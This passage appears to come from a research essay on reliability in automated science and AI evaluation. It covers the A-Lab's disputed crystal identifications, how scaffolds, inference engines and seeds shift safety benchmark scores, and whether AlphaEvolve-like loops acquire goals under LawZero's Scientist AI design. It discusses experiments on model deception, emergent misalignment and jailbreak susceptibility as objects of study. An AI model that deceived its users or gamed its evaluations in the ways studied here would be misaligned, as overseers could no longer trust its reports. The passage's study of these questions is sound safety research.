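The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of crystal structures with properties computed from physics. Szymanski and colleagues took entries that were calculated to be stable or very nearly so and were missing from the main catalogue of experimentally determined structures. They removed compounds with radioactive, toxic or very rare elements, and compositions that appeared in a handbook or in recipes extracted from over 24,000 publications. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 were expected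 to survive in air. They kept those of the 146 that had readily available ingredients.

A machine learning model proposed up to five recipes for each target by adapting recipes for similar materials. For the phosphate MgNi(PO₃)₄, it replaced the barium carbonate in a recipe for a barium magnesium phosphate with nickel oxide. A second model chose the temperature. Robots then mixed the powders, baked them for four hours, ground up the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes. If the target made up less than half of the product, another program could propose new recipes until one worked or none were left.

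The A-Lab's only evidence of what it had made was the X-ray scan. Atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays into peaks at particular angles, and a mixture shows the peaks of all its components. A neural network compared each scan with simulated patterns for known compounds and for the target. A second program then performed Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The A-Lab had no measured pattern for any target, so it used one calculated from the predicted structure.

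### What the critics rejected

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised objections within days. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others in a full reanalysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They examined 43 compounds, the original 41 plus two that staff had made by grinding or heating the samples further. They found significant problems with 42.

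Their detailed count covers the 36 compounds that supposedly made up more than half of the product. (This is not the same 36 as in the correction.) Many of these compounds had more than one problem:

| Problem | Compounds, out of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The calculated pattern is an obviously poor match | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆, where two known compounds and two unreacted ingredients fit much better |
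| The structure used for the fit is not the one predicted | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄, where the fit used a disordered structure |
| A disordered version is already known, and nothing shows that the product is ordered | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆, where the known mineral structure fits adequately |
| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 | MgTi₄(PO₄)₆, reported in 1993 |

Leeman and colleagues accepted that the A-Lab had made three of its targets, a success rate of 5%, but pointed out that other researchers had already reported all three. They found fault with every identification except that of the phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉. The A-Lab's first recipes for this compound failed, but its search program then found one that worked. According to the supplement to the corrected paper, the compound was reported as a new mineral after Szymanski and colleagues had submitted their paper. So the A-Lab can reasonably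 claim to have independently discovered one of the 41 compounds.

### Why the software made these mistakes

The most common problem began with the choice of targets. In many crystals, two kinds of metal atom are spread at random over the same set of positions, which chemists call compositional disorder. Standard calculations can't put half a nickel atom and half a magnesium atom at one position, so the Materials Project gives each metal its own positions. The database can therefore contain an ordered version of a compound that has been known for decades in its disordered form, and an automatic search will count the ordered version as new.

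An X-ray scan often can't distinguish the ordered version of a compound from the disordered one. One target was an ordered oxide of lead, tin and antimony, and chemists had described a disordered version in the 1980s. Tin and antimony have almost the same number of electrons and scatter X-rays almost equally, so the calculated patterns for the two versions are nearly identical. By the formula for expected information gain, a scan that would look the same for either version provides close to zero bits of information, however well it fits the predicted pattern.

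In other cases a scan could have shown whether the compound was ordered or disordered. The ordered version of Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂ should have a strong peak at 17.9°, but the measured pattern matches the disordered version much better. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ the distinguishing peak is at 9.3°, which the A-Lab's scans missed because they started at 10°.

The fitting program had a different weakness, because it was trained and tested on few materials but the A-Lab used it on targets that together contained 33 elements. Szymanski and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on eight scans of one compound, a lithium manganese oxide, and rewarded it for reducing a single number that measures the mismatch between the calculated and measured patterns. They tested it on three samples, all mixtures of the same two powders.

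A small mismatch doesn't prove that the model is right. As Leeman and colleagues explain, a missing peak can increase the mismatch by the same amount as a slightly wrong peak shape, although the missing peak may show that the whole model is wrong. They also argue that a fit to the new compound has to be better than the best fit using known compounds. The neural network's list included known compounds, but the published method describes no automatic step that compared the best explanation that included the target with the best one that excluded it.

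Staff also caused some of the errors. When the program's fit was poor, they took over, and if they suspected disorder, they fitted a disordered version of the target instead. This improved the match, but they were no longer testing the prediction that the experiment was supposed to test.

The A-Lab's stopping rule also made false successes hard to catch. It could propose more recipes after a failure, but it stopped once it appeared to have made the target. It tried about six recipes per target on average. If the software mistook a failed recipe for a success one time in 20 (an invented rate), six failed recipes would produce at least one false success 26% of the time.

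False identifications could also affect other targets. The A-Lab kept a database of 88 reactions inferred from its experiments and used it to skip recipes whose outcomes seemed predictable. This could cut the number of possible experiments by up to 80%, but a misidentified product could cause the A-Lab to skip a recipe that would have worked.

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he presented new evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. In Chemistry World (2024), he accepted that a person could do a better refinement but insisted that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The evidence on ingredients doesn't answer the main objection, because the ordered and disordered versions have the same composition, and a mixture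 of unreacted powders can also have the right average composition.

*Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) dates the official correction to January 2026. Staff refitted every scan by hand and concluded that the A-Lab had made 36 of 57 targets and failed to make 17. The other four were inconclusive because known compounds could produce similar patterns. This count omits a fifty-eighth target, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which Leeman and colleagues had identified as a compound described in 1970.

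Little of the original claim to novelty remains. The original paper said that, to the team's knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had no previous synthesis reports. The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or related materials for 44 of the 57 remaining targets, including 38 of the 42 that the team had originally counted as made but only 6 of the 15 it never made. We would expect this pattern if the A-Lab had mostly remade known materials, although known materials may also be easier to make.

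The two sides still disagree about what counts as success. The correction counts a target as made if the product is an ordered or partly disordered version of it. Under that definition, Szymanski and colleagues can say a scan fits only when the target is included, while their critics say the same scan fits a known disordered compound, and both can be right. For many of the 24 compounds in the table's third row, they may agree about what was made and disagree about what to call it. Leeman and colleagues argue that the distinction matters because disorder can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. It also matters for testing the database, since making the disordered version doesn't confirm a prediction about the ordered one.

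For the products with very poor fits, the disagreement is about what the A-Lab made. The critics' case here is not conclusive, because they worked from published plots and do not claim that their own fits are definitive. For many compounds, they showed that the evidence for the target was inadequate, which does not prove that the target was absent.

Estimates of the software's error rate therefore vary widely. Dairaghi reports that manual inspection found 12% of the identifications wrong, which matches the fall from 41 to 36. Leeman and colleagues reject 40 of 43, or 93%. A predictor that learned the 12% figure would greatly overestimate the A-Lab's reliability in determining whether a predicted structure exists.

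### Why repeating the experiment may not help

Suppose a surprising result has a 2% chance of being true before anyone tests it. One run in 20 is faulty, and a faulty run reports the surprise half the time whether or not it is true. A sound run always gives the right answer. (All these numbers are invented.)

If the surprise is true, the chance of a positive report is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.975. If it is false, the chance is 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025. After one positive report, the chance that the surprise is true is

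(0.02 × 0.975) / (0.02 × 0.975 + 0.98 × 0.025) = 44%

A positive report is 39 times as likely when a surprise is true as when it is false, but true surprises are so rare that more than half of the positive reports are still false.

If a second run is also positive, and its faults are independent of the first run's, the same calculation starting from 44% gives 97%. But if the second run uses the same software, and any fault in the first run produces the same answer again, the second run will be positive whether or not the surprising result is true. The chance then stays at 44%, however many times the run is repeated.

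Real faults are usually a mixture of shared and independent ones. If one pipeline in 40 had a flaw that affected every run in the same way, and all other faults were independent, even an unlimited number of mostly positive repeats would raise the chance that the finding is true to only about 62%.

The A-Lab's original results contain this kind of repetition. Of its 355 recipes, 130 appeared to produce their targets, or about three for each compound the lab claimed to have made. The agreement among these recipes added much less evidence than it normally would, because the same software analyzed all the scans and compared those for each compound with the same predicted structure.

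Even a second laboratory can share the fault if it takes its targets from similar predictions. The Stack's *Scant evidence Google's AI chemistry claims were misleading* quotes two materials scientists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, who found unlikely ordering of metal atoms throughout GNoME, Google DeepMind's database of predicted crystals. Juelsholt's *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* describes the same problem with MatterGen, a Microsoft system for predicting materials. MatterGen's showcase compound, TaCr₂O₆, was disordered when synthesized and was not new.

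The deception experiment could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the grading script counts every false statement as deception, including honest mistakes, and training on stories makes the second copy more forgetful. The second copy will then appear more deceptive than the first, whatever the random seed. Running more seeds would reduce the random error, making the false result look more convincing.

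### What a predictor needs from the laboratory

A predictor trained only on the A-Lab's conclusions could not have discovered the problem. It would have needed the raw X-ray scans, along with the recipe, the temperature and the range of angles. Leeman and colleagues had to recover the scans from published images. Their software had trouble reading the green dots that marked the measurements, so they reconstructed the data by adding the fitted curve to the plotted errors. They acknowledge that this made the data worse.

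LawZero divides data into observations and claims. Under this division, the scan is an observation, but the statement "the powder was Mg₃NiO₄" is only a claim, even though a program produced it.

Raw data become much more useful when someone analyses them by a different method. In the invented example, a second analysis of the first run's data could raise the chance to 97% without a new experiment, if all the faults were in the analysis and the two methods failed independently. For the A-Lab, a second analyst could look for the best explanation of the data that leaves out the target. For the deception experiment, people could read a random sample of the saved answers without seeing the script's grades.

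Reanalysis can't recover data that the original scan didn't collect, such as a peak at 9.3° when the scan starts at 10°. X-ray scans also can't easily distinguish tin from antimony. Those cases need a different measurement, and a predictor given the scan's limits could recommend one. Leeman and colleagues suggest growing small single crystals, which usually reveal a structure more reliably than powder does, and they mention neutron scattering for metals that X-rays can't distinguish.

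According to Dairaghi, the A-Lab group has since published a framework for X-ray analysis that flags ambiguous results for an expert to review. This should help with patterns that the software classifies as ambiguous, but it won't catch wrong results to which the software assigns high confidence, so the expert should also check a random sample of the unflagged results.

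## Safety evaluations whose results change with how they are run

Suppose the predictor recommends measuring a named model's safety on a named benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Two careful laboratories could follow this instruction and get scores almost 20 percentage points apart, because it leaves so much open. This could happen even though the task looks much easier than what the A-Lab attempted, since the questions already exist and a program can score the answers.

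### The same questions through four scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked six leading models of February 2026 the same 2,617 questions in four different ways, collecting 62,808 answers. The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. A combination of XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The fourth tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses.

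Gringras preregistered the study by publicly recording the hypotheses, scoring rules and main analysis before collecting data. Software blinded the grading by removing traces of the scaffold that would show which method had produced each answer. This blinding mattered for the 19% of answers that a language model graded. Fixed rules scored the rest by extracting the letter of the chosen option.

| Deployment | What happens to a question | Safe answers | Change from direct, in points (95% interval) | Number needed to harm |
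|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers in one call | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | The model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) | 133 |
| Multi-agent | The same model criticises its first answer and may revise it once | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) | 119 |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the results | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) | 14 |

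Gringras set a margin of 2 points in advance and treated any effect within it as too small to matter. The effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold fall within that margin, but map-reduce does much worse.

The number needed to harm, a measure borrowed from medicine, is 1 divided by the drop in the proportion of safe answers, here 1/0.073, or about 14. On average, sending 14 questions through map-reduce instead of directly to the model produces about one more unsafe answer. "Unsafe" here means only that the answer failed the benchmark, which for TruthfulQA means picking a wrong answer.

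The number needed to harm also depends on the mix of questions. It is 5 for TruthfulQA and 12 for BBQ, but map-reduce raised the score by 8.4 points on XSTest and OR-Bench. If the four benchmarks had counted equally, the average drop would have been about 4.7 points and the number needed to harm about 21.

Averages across models can also mislead. Map-reduce barely changed the average sycophancy score, but Claude Opus 4.6 became 16.8 points worse at resisting sycophancy and Llama 4 became 18.8 points better. A question to the predictor about whether map-reduce increases sycophancy would therefore need to specify which model the laboratory planned to use.

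Much of the loss seems to occur because the map-reduce scaffold usually left out the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question, so the model worked on the parts without seeing the choices. Gringras restored the options in a test of five models on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of the models, and none of it for Llama 4.

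Even the instruction "use map-reduce" is too vague. On 50 BBQ questions, Gringras's version lowered the DeepSeek V3.2 model's score by 28 points. A version built with LangChain, a popular framework for AI agents, passed the original question to every part and lowered the score by only 4 points.

### Multiple choice or free answers

The importance of the answer options led Gringras to test question format separately. Five models answered 220 questions as multiple choice and again in their own words:

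| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Free answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (a control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format can also change which model looks safest. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in multiple choice, scoring 57% to Opus's 42%, but Opus led in free answers, 75% to 60%.

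These differences don't isolate the effect of format on the models' behaviour, because a language model graded the free answers and a fixed rule scored the letter answers. A lenient grader could account for some of the gap. This hardly matters to someone writing a specification, since it has to include both the format and the grader.

### Faults in a careful study

Preregistration made execution faults easier to see but did not prevent them. Gringras lists nine departures from the registered plan, four of which the final version reversed. One of the other five was a configuration error that limited every answer to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), when the plan allowed 2,048 for scaffolds.

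In a worse fault, the provider used Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer 2,000 sycophancy questions meant for Gemini 3 Pro. Gringras excluded those answers, along with 625 empty ones, 66 whose stored prompt belonged to a different question and 5 that the grader could not score. That left 60,112 answers for the analysis.

Some errors produced striking results that could have been mistaken for findings. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, the scoring program sometimes read the pronoun "I" as the letter of an answer. Two frameworks appeared to differ by 48 points on factual questions, but fixing the bug reduced the gap to 15. In another test, Gringras found that the program had left the answer options out of the BBQ prompts. No model ever chose "unknown" as a result, which had looked like a dramatic increase in bias. Reading the raw prompts and answers exposed both errors.

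The size of the drop also depends on how unreadable answers are scored. Under map-reduce, the scoring program could not extract a letter from 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers. The drop is 14.7 points if those answers are counted as unsafe and 10.7 points if they are left out.

In Gringras's main robustness check, map-reduce lowered safety in all 18 combinations of benchmark, model and rule for handling unreadable answers, so the broad result looks solid. Gringras built the pipeline mainly with Opus, one of the models under test, but safety still drops by 5.6 points when Opus is left out. A laboratory with its own pipeline should still repeat the study.

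### One test, three programs

The problem is older than scaffolds. In 2023, users of a public ranking of language models noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on it than in Meta's own paper. The test was MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the discrepancy to differences between the programs that ran it:

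| Program | What counted as the model's answer | LLaMA 65B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, from Berkeley | The most probable of the letters A to D | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| HELM, from Stanford | Whatever the model wrote next | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| Harness, from EleutherAI | The most probable of the four full answers, letter and text together | 48.8% | 52.7% |

LLaMA beat Falcon in two of the programs and lost to it in the third.

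The prompts differed slightly. The original and HELM prompts opened with a line naming the subject, which the Harness left out. HELM and the Harness put "Question:" before the question, and the Harness added "Choices:" before the options.

The scoring differed more. Suppose the most probable next word is "Zygote", but the correct letter is more probable than the other three. The original program would mark the answer correct because it compares only the four letters, while HELM would mark it wrong.

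The Harness multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which can favour short answers. If a correct answer has ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, its total probability is about 0.11. A wrong answer with three tokens at 0.6 each has a total of about 0.22, so it is selected instead. Adjusting for length would reverse the result, but the adjustment is another setting to specify.

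Hugging Face did not test the prompts and the scoring separately. The scoring probably mattered more, since a missing subject line seems unlikely to lower LLaMA's score by 15 points. No simple correction could convert one program's scores into another's, because the Harness lowered the scores of the strongest models and raised those of some of the weakest.

EleutherAI's program later adopted scoring closer to the original. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) published every raw prompt and prediction. But programs still differ in how they run newer tests. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* lists different prompts and default settings for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Developers' reported scores on that test do match independent runs, so differences in set-up don't always matter, but a laboratory can't tell which ones do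 without trying them.

### The software and hardware underneath

Even when the prompt and scoring are fixed, results can change with the inference engine, the software that loads a trained model and generates its answers. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on five engines and a reference program, keeping the weights, prompts, hardware and numerical precision the same. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 78.5% with the reference program and 61.9% with the Ollama engine. The model's vulnerability to jailbreak prompts varied by 8.9 points between engines.

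These cases are extreme, and three of the other engines came within 0.3 points of the reference on the same mathematics test. But the Ollama score was identical across twelve random seeds, so more repeats would only have made it look more trustworthy. Reruns at the A-Lab had the same problem because they shared faults. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), only about 36% of papers that ran language models locally and released no code named the engine they used.

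Results can also vary because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. If each sum is rounded to three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 gives 1,010.

A graphics processor (GPU) usually handles several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. Adding numbers in a different order can slightly change the total, and that can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. Everything after that token may then differ.

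A model's answers to the same prompt can vary even at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes asking a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting, which produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

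Doing the calculations in an order that doesn't depend on the batch made all 1,000 answers identical, but in a speed test with a smaller model it raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for repeatable output roughly halved the speed of a whole batch. The fix also may not carry over to other hardware. In the tests reported in *EigenAI* (2026), outputs from two machines always matched when their GPUs were the same type and never matched when the types differed.

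Changing the hardware or batch size can change a model's score, by amounts that vary a lot between tests. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tried 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, all at temperature 0. Across these combinations, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1 point. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones removed nearly all the variation.

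In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models, running each prompt five times at each temperature. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of the prompts received different verdicts across runs at temperature 0, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1, where the model samples more freely. Some of these changes came from the language model that judged the answers.

### Training the same model twice

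Results vary more in experiments that involve training. A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. In the deception experiment, the seed would set the order in which each copy sees the dialogues and the starting values of any weights that fine-tuning adds.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless instruction data, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each fine-tuned model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of this difference came from sampling the answers at temperature 0.7.

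Fine-tuning made the models less safe with every seed, but the answers to finer questions might depend on the seed. For example, the fine-tuned Llama models were on average more harmful at a higher temperature, though Fraser and colleagues note that researchers who had trained only one copy might have concluded otherwise.

The usual error bars don't cover variation between training runs. With 1,000 test questions, the choice of questions gives a margin of error of about 3.4 points, but *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that differences between training runs were roughly twice as large. If everyone used the same seed, this variation would be harder to see but would still exist. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found no seed that was better across tasks, not even the popular 42.

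Seeds have a direct effect on how much an experiment is worth. Suppose that deception rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that lying characters raise the rate by 5 points if the imitation theory is true and not at all otherwise. The laboratory calls the result positive if the gap is at least 3 points. (The numbers are invented, and they ignore other sources of error.)

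| Seeds for each dataset | Positive under the imitation theory | Positive under the approval theory | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.15 bits |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.54 bits |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.77 bits |

Using five seeds instead of one requires five times as much training but provides only about 3.7 times as much information. A laboratory may still have no better option, because a single seed leaves a one-in-four chance of a false positive.

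### What it means to repeat an experiment

"Repeat the run" can mean at least three things, and a predictor needs to know which one the laboratory intends.

An exact rerun uses the same code, weights, data, seeds and hardware. If the arithmetic is repeatable, the output should match the original to the last digit. A mismatch reveals a fault, such as a corrupted file or an unrecorded software change, but matching output adds no information about why chat models deceive.

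Rerunning an evaluation with the same code and data but a new random seed shows how much the result depends on chance. However, a grading script that counts honest mistakes as lies will make that error with every seed.

A rebuild starts from the written description, preferably with different people and new code. It can expose a bug in the original code, and it also tests the specification. If the two results differ, either experiment may contain a mistake, or the description may omit something that matters. Finding the cause can take longer than the original experiment.

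Earlier research had found that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated topics. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, the model from the original finding, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently across seeds. The effect also appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the coding task. Whether a laboratory sees it may therefore depend on when training stops, a detail that is easy to leave out of a specification.

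### A specification for one evaluation

Here is an invented specification for testing the two kinds of model in the deception experiment. The third column lists defaults that a scripted executor might apply without reporting them, and the last column lists changes that a person might make without noticing.

| Item | Specification | Silent default in a script | Unnoticed change by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
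| Model version | Ten fine-tuned copies, five per dataset, each identified by a digital fingerprint of its weights | The newest file in the folder | Choosing the saved version that seems to work best |
| Prompt | 500 questions from one reviewed file, with the exact system message and no answer options | The testing library's own template and system message | Rewording a question that seems unclear |
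| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, four answers per question, at most 2,048 tokens | Another temperature, one answer, a limit of 1,024 tokens | Asking again after a strange answer |
| Scaffold | One direct call, with no tools and no memory of earlier questions | Automatic retries | Testing in a chat window that keeps the conversation |
| Engine and hardware | Named engine and version, 32-bit arithmetic, batches of 16, one type of GPU | Whatever version is installed, with 16-bit arithmetic | Moving some jobs to a machine that happens to be free |
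| Grader | A named model version with a written definition of deception, blind to the training data | The provider's latest version | Loosening the definition after reading many answers |
| Number of seeds | Five for training, the same five for each dataset, and four for sampling | One seed, often 42 | Replacing a training run that looks wrong |
| Exclusions | None. Repeat requests lost to server errors; count empty, cut-off and unreadable answers as not deceptive, and report how many there were | Dropping every answer that the program can't read | Deciding what to exclude after seeing the scores |
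| Analysis | Average the five copies for each dataset; positive if the gap is at least 3 points; publish all ten rates | Treating all 20,000 answers as independent | Moving the margin after seeing the gap |

The default in the last row is easy to miss because it makes the result look precise. The experiment has 20,000 answers but only ten trained models, and the uncertainty about the effect of training depends mainly on those ten models.

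A fixed form like the one at Ginkgo's laboratory can't catch a missing setting that nobody thought to include, so the software's log should also cover settings the specification leaves out. People can't list changes they didn't notice. A laboratory that relies on people could therefore give the specification to two engineers who don't confer, and compare their prompts, settings and scores on a small sample before paying for the full run.

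## Fixed programs that query a model, run its proposals and query it again

A script that runs one evaluation from a complete specification is a narrow tool. Suppose an engineer adds a few lines so that, when the evaluation ends, the script sends the score to a language model, asks for a better experiment, runs it and repeats the process all night. The script is still fixed, and the model still only answers questions. But each run now depends on the results of earlier ones, and by morning the score may be far higher than any single answer from the model would have achieved.

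LawZero's design for the Scientist AI puts any actions in fixed code of this kind, so it matters whether the combination of code and model is an agent. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a good case to examine because its code, model and source of goals are easy to tell apart.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve grew out of an earlier Google DeepMind system called FunSearch. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used FunSearch on the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The problem is to find the most points one can pick from a grid with three positions in each dimension so that no three lie on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, far too many to try every selection.

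The team wrote a short program that adds points one at a time, always taking the highest-priority point that breaks no rule, and had a model write only the function that sets the priorities. A fixed evaluator then ran the program and counted the points.

The model was Codey, a code-writing model whose weights stayed fixed. Each prompt contained two earlier functions, in order of score, and the opening line of a third for the model to write. Software discarded any program that crashed, ran too long or gave an invalid answer. It stored the rest in a database and favoured short, high-scoring programs when it chose the next pair. The database held several separate populations to stop the search from settling on one idea. Every so often, the software wiped the worst half of them and restarted each from a top program in a surviving population.

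The search began with a function that gave every point the same priority. After about a million samples, it had found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, the largest anyone had found. On a related problem, people noticed that one of the programs treated groups of coordinates symmetrically, and they used that symmetry to go well beyond the program's result.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, extended the method from single functions of 10 to 20 lines to whole files with hundreds of lines. The user supplies a starting program, with comments marking the parts that the model may rewrite, and an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. The software then repeats six steps:

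1. Draw a parent program and a few others from the database.
2. Build a prompt from them, including their scores and any background material from the user.
3. Ask a language model for an edit to the parent program.
4. Apply the edit.
5. Run the new program and score it.
6. Store the program and its score in the database.

AlphaEvolve used two Gemini models from early 2025 to write edits, a fast one that produced many ideas and a stronger one that produced fewer but better ideas. With these models, it needed thousands of samples where FunSearch had needed millions, so it could use around 100 hours of computing to score a single program.

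Optional features can make the software around the model less fixed. In one, a language model grades qualities that are hard to write into an evaluation function, such as how simple a program is. In another, the model suggests instructions for its own prompts, which evolve in a separate database, so the search also changes how the software queries the model.

### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications, using complex numbers. The textbook method takes 64, and a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49 when applied twice. In the 56 years between Strassen's method and AlphaEvolve's, nobody found one with fewer than 49 that worked for real or complex numbers and could be applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

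The saving grows with the size of the matrix because the method can be applied to blocks within blocks. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix allows five levels of blocks, so the new method needs (48/49)⁵, or about 90%, of the multiplications the old one needs.

The 48-multiplication method came from a search program that the model edited. The model started from a standard algorithm that adjusts numbers step by step to reduce an error. The evaluator ran each edited program from several random starting points on several matrix sizes, and recorded the smallest number of multiplications found and how often the program found it. It also rounded the numbers in each method to whole or half numbers, so that any successful method was exact.

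AlphaEvolve beat the best known multiplication method for 14 of the matrix sizes that Novikov and colleagues tried. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* sets the next challenge for 4 × 4 matrices, which is to multiply them using 47 scalar multiplications.

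Anyone can check this result by multiplying out the method, without having to trust the model. Experiments on AI are harder to score because a lucky random seed can put a useless edit at the top of the database and skew later prompts, much as lucky colony counts could in the cloning study.

### Where the goal comes from

AlphaEvolve moves steadily towards higher scores even though no part of it needs a plan. The model answers one request to improve one program, the evaluator does arithmetic, and the database follows a rule for choosing what to show the model next.

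Much of the progress comes from selecting among the model's proposals. The matrix program took 15 successive edits. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 20 proposed edits is an improvement. A model that wrote 15 edits in a row without feedback would get them all right about once in 33 billion billion attempts. If software keeps each improvement and discards everything else, the same 15 steps take about 300 proposals.

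In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues count it as a statistical sign of intention when a system reliably produces an outcome that undirected behaviour would almost never reach. They add that finding such an outcome requires a signal of how close the search is getting, and they keep that signal out of the predictor's training. AlphaEvolve's evaluator provides this signal from outside the model, so by their standard AlphaEvolve as a whole behaves like a narrow agent.

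A practical test is to change the score and leave everything else alone. If the user rewards slow programs instead of fast ones, AlphaEvolve will start producing slow programs, with the same model and the same database rule. So the system has a goal, and the goal is in the evaluation function. The same test gives different answers for other kinds of execution software:

| Arrangement | Affordances | Knowledge and memory | Effect of changing the score |
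|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of runs | Start the listed runs | None | None |
| Automatic stopping | Start the listed runs and end some early | Scores of the runs in progress | Different runs finish |
| An optimiser that picks settings | Try any settings within ranges that people have set | All past settings and scores | Different settings come next |
| AlphaEvolve | Run any code in the marked parts of a program | Past programs, plus a language model's general knowledge | Different code survives |
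| A loop that retrains its model | Run whatever the executor can turn into code | The same, plus what training has added to the weights | The model keeps proposing what earned the old reward until further training changes it |

With a fixed list, people write perhaps 40 combinations of settings and a program runs them all. Automatic stopping compares the runs in progress and ends those doing badly. Google Vizier, a service for tuning systems, fits a statistical model to the settings and scores so far and uses it to pick the next settings. AlphaEvolve gives a language model earlier programs and their scores and has it write new code. A loop that retrains its model also uses the scores as rewards to update the model's weights.

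Goals appear early in this sequence. A program that ends poor runs already has a standard for which results are better, but it can only use that standard to stop runs. AlphaEvolve has a mild version of this, because users can set tests of increasing difficulty, and a candidate program that fails an easy test never reaches the hard ones. Stopping early saves computation, but it will also drop a training method that starts slowly and finishes well.

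Vizier adds a lasting record of results and a rule for choosing what to try next. On a small scale, it divides the work as LawZero proposes, with one component predicting scores and the separate rule using those predictions to choose. Each time new results arrive, the software refits the predictor to the larger dataset, which consequence-invariant training permits. The predictor does not aim for any particular result, but the system as a whole still searches for high scores. Consequence-invariant training therefore can't prevent a system from having a goal if the code around the predictor supplies one.

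AlphaEvolve has much the same kind of goal as Vizier, but it is more powerful because it knows more and can take more kinds of action. Vizier can only choose values that people have allowed, much like GPT-5 at Ginkgo's laboratory. In an illustrative example from Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve's model adds layers to an image classifier and replaces its training algorithm, changes that people don't have to list in advance.

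People can widen the affordances further by using the results. AlphaEvolve found a better scheduling method for Google's data centres and sped up the training of the Gemini models it relies on. Faster training is a form of feedback, but it doesn't reward Gemini for its proposals, so the rule against such rewards doesn't apply.

Letting prompts evolve is a borderline case. The model's weights don't change, but the software keeps the instructions that led to high scores, so the model's answers may shift in ways nobody chose. Bengio and colleagues require every selection made by the scaffold to follow explicit, audited criteria. A score is explicit enough to meet that requirement, but a database of instructions that a model wrote for itself would need a separate audit.

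### Using results to retrain the model

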